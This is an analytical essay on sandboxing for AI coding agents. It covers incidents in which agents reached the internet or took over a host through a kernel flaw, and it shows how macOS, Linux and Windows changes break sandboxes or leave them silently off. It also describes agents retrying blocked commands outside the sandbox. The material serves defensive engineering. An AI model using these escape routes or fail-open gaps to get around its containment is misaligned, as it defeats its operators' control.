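The incidents can be sorted by whether stronger isolation around the vulnerable program would have prevented them.

| Incident | What gave way | Would stronger isolation have helped? |
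|---|---|---|
| Cowork upload | A permitted address that accepted uploads to any account | No |
| Anthropic's tests | Internet access left open by mistake | No |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Internet access given on purpose | No |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | Unknown flaws in a service outside the sandbox | No |
| OpenAI's agents take over a machine | A published flaw in a shared kernel | Probably |

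On this evidence, configuration looks more important than the choice of primitive. But the fourth case does not fit neatly, because the flaws in the package service were new and no update existed. OpenAI could have avoided them only by giving agents less access to the service, or none.

The list is also a skewed sample. It comes mostly from two companies with large security teams, and Anthropic already used gVisor and virtual machines in some of its products. Where the isolation is strong, the remaining failures will be in the network rules and the software around it. A developer who runs an agent in a privileged container may have different problems. Undetected escapes are missing from the list too.

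A 2026 kernel flaw known as Copy Fail shows an advantage of microVMs over containers. It could let a program in one container affect every other container on the same host. E2B says its customers were safe because each sandbox has its own kernel, and because its guest kernels don't include the vulnerable module. E2B is advertising its product, but the first reason follows from how microVMs work. Even a product that was late to patch Firecracker was better protected against Copy Fail than a fully configured container on a host that still lacked the kernel patch.

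The choice of primitive affects how much damage a missed patch can do. An outdated kernel under a container puts the whole host at risk, while an outdated guest kernel endangers only one sandbox. This difference will matter more as agents get better at finding and exploiting flaws, because operators will have less time to install each patch. Neither patching nor the choice of primitive helps if a configuration error lets the sandbox reach an address it shouldn't.

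Direct measurements of configuration would be better evidence than a handful of incidents. Andronchik and Lokhmakov plan a second study that covers default settings, network controls and the handling of secrets, among other things. OpenAI acted within days of the discovery, without waiting for such evidence. It required a microVM for every workload in the affected environment, blocked all their outgoing traffic at first, and later removed the package service from that environment.

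## When a platform owner deprecates, restricts or neglects a primitive

OpenAI could put every workload in a microVM because it controlled the machines. An agent on a customer's laptop has to work with whatever isolation primitives Apple, Microsoft or a Linux distributor provides, and a system update can change them.

### Five ways support can fail

| What the owner does | Documented case | Effect |
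|---|---|---|
| Removes an interface | Apple dropped Seatbelt's named profiles in macOS 27 | OpenSSH stopped compiling, while agents with custom profiles carried on |
| Changes behaviour without notice | The zsh shell needs more system information on macOS 26 | zsh fails under a very strict profile, with no error message |
| Restricts a working primitive | Ubuntu limits user namespaces | bubblewrap cannot start without an exemption |
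| Repairs a fault slowly | Very long Seatbelt profiles crash the compiler | Lix cannot sandbox some software builds |
| Leaves a resource uncovered | Landlock had no UDP rules before Linux 7.2 | Data can leave by a route that no rule mentions |

Operating systems keep gaining features, and a policy's default determines what happens to features it doesn't mention. Under a Seatbelt profile that starts from `(deny default)`, a new kind of request fails, and a program that needs it may crash. Under `(allow default)`, or in a Landlock ruleset that never declares the new kind of action, the request goes through. Users report crashes quickly, but a gap in enforcement can last for years, as the TCP Fast Open hole in Landlock did.

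Even an announced change can be hard to recognise when it causes a failure. Earlier versions of macOS prompted the user before a program opened data belonging to another developer's app. According to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, macOS 27 denies access by default, and the user has to grant it in the privacy settings. The function that looks up a shared folder still returns a normal path, so the failure comes later, with an error that looks like a missing file. An agent that got this error might well try to recreate a file that already exists.

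Slow repair is harder to document because owners rarely publish repair schedules. Lovelace reported the compiler crash to Apple in March 2025, in a bug report that linked to two older discussions of it among the developers of Nix, the project Lix descends from. Apple's engineers gave no date for a repair.

A customer's IT department can also restrict a primitive. The *Windows* page of OpenAI's Codex documentation explains that company policy may forbid the new user accounts or firewall rules that Codex's stronger sandbox needs. Sometimes Codex creates the accounts but Windows blocks them from starting commands, and each command fails with error 1385.

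### Cursor on macOS 26

A user of Cursor's command-line agent reported that every sandboxed command failed on macOS 26.5 with no output. The user said this happened because zsh, the default shell on a Mac, reads several hardware values from the kernel when it starts, and Cursor's sandbox profile did not allow those reads. A test supported the claim about zsh, using a profile that let programs start other processes and read any file but denied everything else. Under that profile, the older shell bash ran normally, but zsh exited before running anything.

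In *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a Cursor staff member confirmed the test but not the explanation. When they ran the real Cursor sandbox on the same version of macOS, zsh worked. Cursor's profile allows more hardware values than the bare one, apparently including those zsh needs. The staff member suspected a different refusal or something in the user's shell configuration, asked for a debug log, and suggested turning the sandbox off in the meantime. The user replied that it seemed to be working again and the same problem had gone away once before after a request for help. Nobody posted a log or identified a fix.

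So zsh does need access that a minimal profile lacks, but it is unknown whether this caused the failure in Cursor. Similar failures have a clearer cause. In *Numpy segfaults when imported in an agent sandbox*, max_at_opentrons reported that Python crashed in Cursor's sandbox when it loaded an older version of NumPy, a library for numerical work. The same command worked outside the sandbox. A contributor to Codex had already traced an identical crash to one value, the number of physical processor cores, and Cursor's staff agreed this was the cause. They suggested a newer version of NumPy, which uses Apple's own mathematics library and avoids the problem.

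*Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS* describes a similar problem, in which the compiler for the Mojo programming language crashed when Codex's sandbox stopped it from reading the size of the processor's caches. Neither case required Apple to change anything. The agent makers had not known what every developer's tools would request, and Apple does not publish a list.

Some apparent sandbox failures have other causes. After one user moved to a new Mac with macOS 26.2, browser tests no longer ran when Cursor's agent started them. In *Playwright failing inside Cursor AI sandbox on Mac w/Tahoe 26.2*, Cursor's staff blamed a missing local network permission, and a user confirmed that their advice worked. The new laptop also had a different version of Cursor, so the macOS update may not have been responsible.

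Another user spent three hours on a fresh installation where every command failed. Cursor's staff suggested a mode that disables the sandbox and asks before each command, but the commands still failed. The error message in *In the Cursor IDE and CLI, when the agent tries to run* contained the path `bin/zsh`, without the leading slash, so `sandbox-exec` looked for the shell in the wrong place. A different user worked around this by giving the full path.

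In two of these four Cursor cases, staff suggested disabling the sandbox before anyone knew what was wrong. Such advice is understandable, because a developer with a broken agent wants to get back to work, but a user who follows it has little reason to switch the sandbox back on.

### What agents do without a working sandbox

The security consultancy NCC Group notes that some coding agents leave their sandboxes off by default and that protection differs between operating systems. Agents also differ in how they respond when a sandbox they are supposed to use is unavailable.

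| Agent | What it does | How the user can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Runs commands without the sandbox | Set `failIfUnavailable`, and it exits at startup instead |
| Codex on macOS | Refuses a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen policy | Choose a policy that Seatbelt can enforce, or full access |
| Codex on Linux | Warns at startup if bubblewrap cannot create its namespaces | Fix the namespaces, or select the older Landlock sandbox |
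| Codex on Windows | Switches to a weaker sandbox if the administrator setup fails | Get the setup approved |
| Cursor | Uses a command allowlist for the rest of the session | Require approval for every command |
| Sandlock | Refuses to run on a kernel older than Linux 6.12 | Install a newer kernel |

When its sandbox is unavailable, Cursor falls back on command allowlists, which name the commands an agent may run without approval. Cursor had itself criticised this method in *Agent Sandboxing*, explaining that users' lists were often too broad. An entry for `zsh` permits any shell command, and even `find`, which searches for files, can run other programs. Cursor built the sandbox to avoid having to write very detailed allowlists.

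OpenAI has made Codex stricter over time. An earlier version continued with Landlock alone when Linux refused to create user namespaces. According to OpenAI's notes on that change, the earlier version then skipped the step that made certain folders read-only, so a command could run without some of its restrictions.

In March 2026 OpenAI changed Codex to reject policies that the older Landlock sandbox cannot enforce. In OpenAI's example, the agent may write to `/code` and `/code/secrets/tmp` but may not read `/code/secrets`. Landlock cannot block a folder inside a permitted one, so Codex refuses the policy if the user insists on Landlock. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes similar refusals on Windows, where the weaker sandbox cannot enforce every combination of rules.

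On Windows, though, Codex still falls back to a weaker sandbox when it can't use the stronger setup. OpenAI says the fallback keeps the limits on files but, like Codex's first Windows sandbox, has no firewall rule to enforce the network block. A company that blocks the stronger setup to protect its laptops may therefore leave its developers with the weaker sandbox.

Sandlock checks the kernel's Landlock version at startup and has no weaker mode. Wang and Zheng also provide a `check` command that lists the features the kernel supports, so a developer can test a machine before depending on it. Having no weaker mode is the safest behaviour in the table, and probably the easiest to adopt in a new tool with few users on old kernels. If Anthropic made Claude Code equally strict, it would stop working on native Windows, where it has no sandbox. A company that sets `failIfUnavailable` for its developers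 has to exempt native Windows machines or move their users to Windows Subsystem for Linux or a container.

### How a sandbox can disappear unnoticed

Developers mostly notice a sandbox when it blocks something. If it is missing, `npm install` still finishes, the tests still pass, and the log of blocked actions is empty, as it would be with a harmless package. In May 2026 Anthropic documented a warning that Claude Code shows before it runs commands without the sandbox. The warning helps only if the developer is watching the terminal, so it would be missed if the agent were left running overnight.

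Commands that cannot run in the sandbox normally go back through Claude Code's permission checks, so failing open does not always remove all oversight. But users approve most prompts, and there are no prompts in the mode that bypasses permissions.

Commands can also run outside a sandbox that still works. Suppose a macOS update makes npm fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Ana has a rule that allows `npm *`. Claude may retry the failed command outside the sandbox, and according to Anthropic, a rule that matches the command also approves the retry. Every installation could then run with all of Ana's rights and without a prompt, while her settings still show the sandbox as on.

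`failIfUnavailable` would not prevent this, because the sandbox did start. Ana would also have to set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which is labeled strict sandbox mode in the settings panel. Strict mode alone stops the retries, but Claude Code still runs commands without the sandbox if it cannot start, so she needs both settings.

Sometimes only part of a sandbox is missing. On Linux, Claude Code's seccomp filter is an optional component that blocks Unix sockets. Without it, the sandbox still starts and limits access to files and ordinary network traffic. But on Windows Subsystem for Linux, a command can use a Unix socket to start a Windows program outside the sandbox if the filter is missing. Anthropic earlier said that the sandbox blocks this route, but now says the filter must be installed for it to do so. The settings panel lists the missing filter, but users have no obvious reason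 to look there if their commands all work.

GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the runtime behind Claude Code's sandbox. Under the strictest policy, which lists no permitted domains, the runtime did not properly enforce the network limits, so a user who meant to block all network access might have left it unrestricted. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

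In *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, a Cursor user described a possible gap in the command-line agent's sandbox. The agent had been reporting that the sandbox was unavailable, but the warning disappeared after the user restarted the terminal program. Without a further test, that would have looked like proof of a repair. The user then had the agent write a line to a file in the home folder, outside the project, and chose to run the command in the sandbox. The command created the file, and nobody in the discussion explained why.

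Failing closed avoids these silent losses, but it only helps while people leave the sandbox on. In *Linux sandbox: agent unable to run commands*, a thread on Google's AI developer forum, a user reported that an agent could no longer run commands in its sandbox and was asking the user to run them instead. The user asked for a way to disable the sandbox or go back to an older version. Failing closed allows time for a repair, but if the repair takes weeks, many users will turn the sandbox off.

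### Whether Seatbelt will last

There is a reasonable case for relying on Seatbelt even though its command and function are deprecated. Apple uses the kernel engine to confine its own services, and App Sandbox needs it too. In the 2025 discussion Willison started, mike_hearn argued that Apple could not remove Seatbelt, or even break its compatibility, without breaking Chrome and risking a legal fight. Gas Town also concluded that Seatbelt would not go away soon, and read the deprecation as a request not to use it.

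Another participant, bdash, agreed that the engine would stay. But Apple updates only its own profiles when its libraries change, so third-party profiles can keep breaking even if the engine lasts for decades.

Chrome applies its own sandbox profiles through functions in Apple's library, which gives Apple a reason to keep those functions as well as the sandbox engine. Apple is probably less likely to remove the functions than `sandbox-exec`, which Chrome doesn't need. If Apple removed only that command, an agent maker could replace it with a small launcher that calls the same functions as Chrome.

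But browsers are a poor guide to agents on macOS, as they are on Windows. Google can adapt Chrome's sandboxed code to a new version of macOS, but an agent runs zsh, NumPy, Mojo and whatever else a developer has installed. Apple could change what those programs need and break an agent's sandbox profile without affecting Chrome.

Apple could also keep the functions but require an entitlement to use them, as it does for Endpoint Security. That would again favour large companies over volunteers who distribute source code. Apple has announced no such plan, but the argument from Chrome doesn't rule it out.

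OpenSSH shows that a program's popularity does little to protect the system interfaces it relies on. Developers use it widely and Apple includes it in macOS, yet Apple removed the profile that the public version used. The first report in the thread Janiyan contributed to came on June 9, 2026, while the new developer tools were in beta. The break seems to have surprised people despite the long deprecation.

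### Notice periods and successors

Apple's replacement of kernel extensions is the closest precedent. These add-ons ran inside the macOS kernel, and makers of virus scanners and firewalls depended on them. In June 2019 Apple told developers it would phase many of them out. It released Endpoint Security that October, and in March 2020 macOS began warning users about extensions that relied on deprecated interfaces. From November 2020, macOS 11 refused by default to load extensions that used interfaces Apple had replaced. Users could still allow some of them, but on Macs with Apple's own processors they first had to lower a security setting.

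Developers therefore had about seventeen months to move to a documented successor, but the successor was incomplete. macOS 11 initially let about fifty of Apple's own programs bypass third-party firewalls built on the new network interface, although the old extensions could have filtered those programs' traffic. Apple removed the exemption in early 2021, after security researchers complained.

Microsoft gave less notice for Defender Application Guard, which opened untrusted websites in a small virtual machine. It announced the deprecation in December 2023 and left the feature out of Windows 11 24H2, released in October 2024. That release also dropped the interface that let other developers use the same isolation. Microsoft pointed customers to security features in its Edge browser, but these do not open web pages in a separate virtual machine.

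| Interface | Time from notice to loss | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel extensions on macOS | About 17 months, until macOS blocked them by default | Endpoint Security and related interfaces, with early gaps |
| Defender Application Guard | About 10 months, until the next major Windows version | Browser protections without a virtual machine |
| Seatbelt's named profiles | About 9 to 14 years, depending on which notice counts | App Sandbox, which works differently |

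Apple may remove an interface even after leaving it deprecated for a decade. In its notes for macOS 26, Apple announced the removal of six options for syncing an app's database, all deprecated for more than ten years. Programs compiled with the new tools get errors if they use those options. Older programs get warnings and keep their data, but it no longer syncs. Apple had offered a replacement for six years by then. Although these options are unrelated to sandboxing, their removal weakens the argument that Apple will leave an old interface alone because it has done so for years.

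In these cases, whether a replacement existed mattered more to developers than how much notice they got. A firewall company could rewrite its product for the new network interface, while a developer who had used Application Guard to isolate files had to find another product. Agent makers on macOS fall between these two cases. App Sandbox cannot express the example policy, and the new Endpoint Security function requires an entitlement and a program to evaluate each action. If Apple extends that function, agent makers will have reason to prepare for stricter rules on custom profiles, because Apple released the successor to kernel extensions about a year before it blocked the old interface.

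### Tests, bundled tools and extra layers

The easiest remedy is a self-test at startup. Codex's trial run of bubblewrap would detect Ubuntu's restriction, but it tests only whether a sandbox can start. Detecting problems like Cursor's unexplained file and Anthropic's network bug requires probes like OpenParallax's, which attempt forbidden actions to check that the sandbox blocks them.

Anthropic recommends a manual version of this test. The user asks Claude to run a few commands, one of which tries to create `~/sandbox-probe` in the home folder. If the file appears, the sandbox is probably off. Claude has to run the commands, because those that users type into Claude Code themselves usually run outside the sandbox. Tests of this kind only work if their commands are run in the same way as the agent's real ones.

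A good self-test should also include actions that ought to succeed, such as starting the user's shell or loading a common library. Such a check would have revealed the NumPy problem before a developer lost time to it. The whole set takes little time and could run after every system update. It cannot find a leak that nobody thought to test for, but it would expose several of the silent failures described above.

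An agent maker can also bundle its own copy of a tool, which guards against a missing or outdated package but cannot supply a kernel or override a distributor's policy. OpenAI's bundled bubblewrap failed on Ubuntu because of the distributor's policy. In *AppArmor user namespace creation restrictions cause many applications to crash with SIGTRAP*, a participant warned another developer that exempting a private copy from the restrictions would be no safer than exempting the system's copy. A company that bundles a tool must also release security fixes for it, and products with frozen versions show how easily companies neglect this.

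An agent maker can also leave users without a sandbox, even when the platform owner has changed nothing. Because OpenAI adopted bubblewrap, Codex 0.115 dropped support for version 1 of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which cannot create user namespaces. At first, commands there failed with an obscure bubblewrap error. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, a change in April 2026 made Codex recognise the old system and explain that it was unsupported.

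Combining primitives protects against a gap in any one of them. When Wang and Zheng published their paper, Landlock could not restrict UDP traffic or the messages that `ping` uses, so Sandlock sent that traffic to its supervisor, which refused anything the policy did not allow. Primitives work less well as replacements for each other. Landlock, for example, cannot express every rule that bubblewrap can. On macOS, an agent maker could combine Seatbelt with Endpoint Security to guard against a bug in one of them, but this would help much less against a change in Apple's policy, because Apple owns both.

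### Virtual machines and support commitments

A virtual machine reduces the number of things the platform owner can break. The agent's maker chooses the kernel, shell and libraries inside it and updates them together, as Apple does with its own services. An update to zsh on the host would not affect a Linux guest. The agent still needs the host's hypervisor interface, but Apple documents it and supports third-party products that use it.

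Apple seems to be making this route easier. Clauday's *Apple Container Machine* describes a persistent Linux environment for macOS, which Apple announced in June 2026, where each container has its own virtual machine. It would suit an agent working on a web server but not one that builds Mac apps, and Ana would still have to share folders and set up her tools again. Using a virtual machine also doesn't guarantee that a feature will last, since Microsoft retired Application Guard, which was one. Agent makers are probably safer relying on a general hypervisor interface, which many products need, than on a finished feature that its owner can drop.

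For work that has to run on macOS, only Apple can credibly commit to supporting the sandbox. It could do so without freezing the whole profile language, by supporting a base profile that lists what the system's shells and libraries need and updating it with each release. Agent makers could add their own rules for the project folder and the network. Apple would stay free to change its libraries, and a new version of zsh would be less likely to break agents' sandboxes. Apple already maintains a similar file, `system.sb`, which its services' profiles import. Outsiders can import it too, but Apple doesn't promise that it will keep working for them.

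Agent makers don't have to wait for that. The same NumPy crash affected both Codex and Cursor, and users reported the zsh problem in both Cursor and Claude Code. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the code that generates their profiles. They could maintain a common list of the system values that developer tools need and test it against each macOS beta. They would then have several months to find a change before their customers do.
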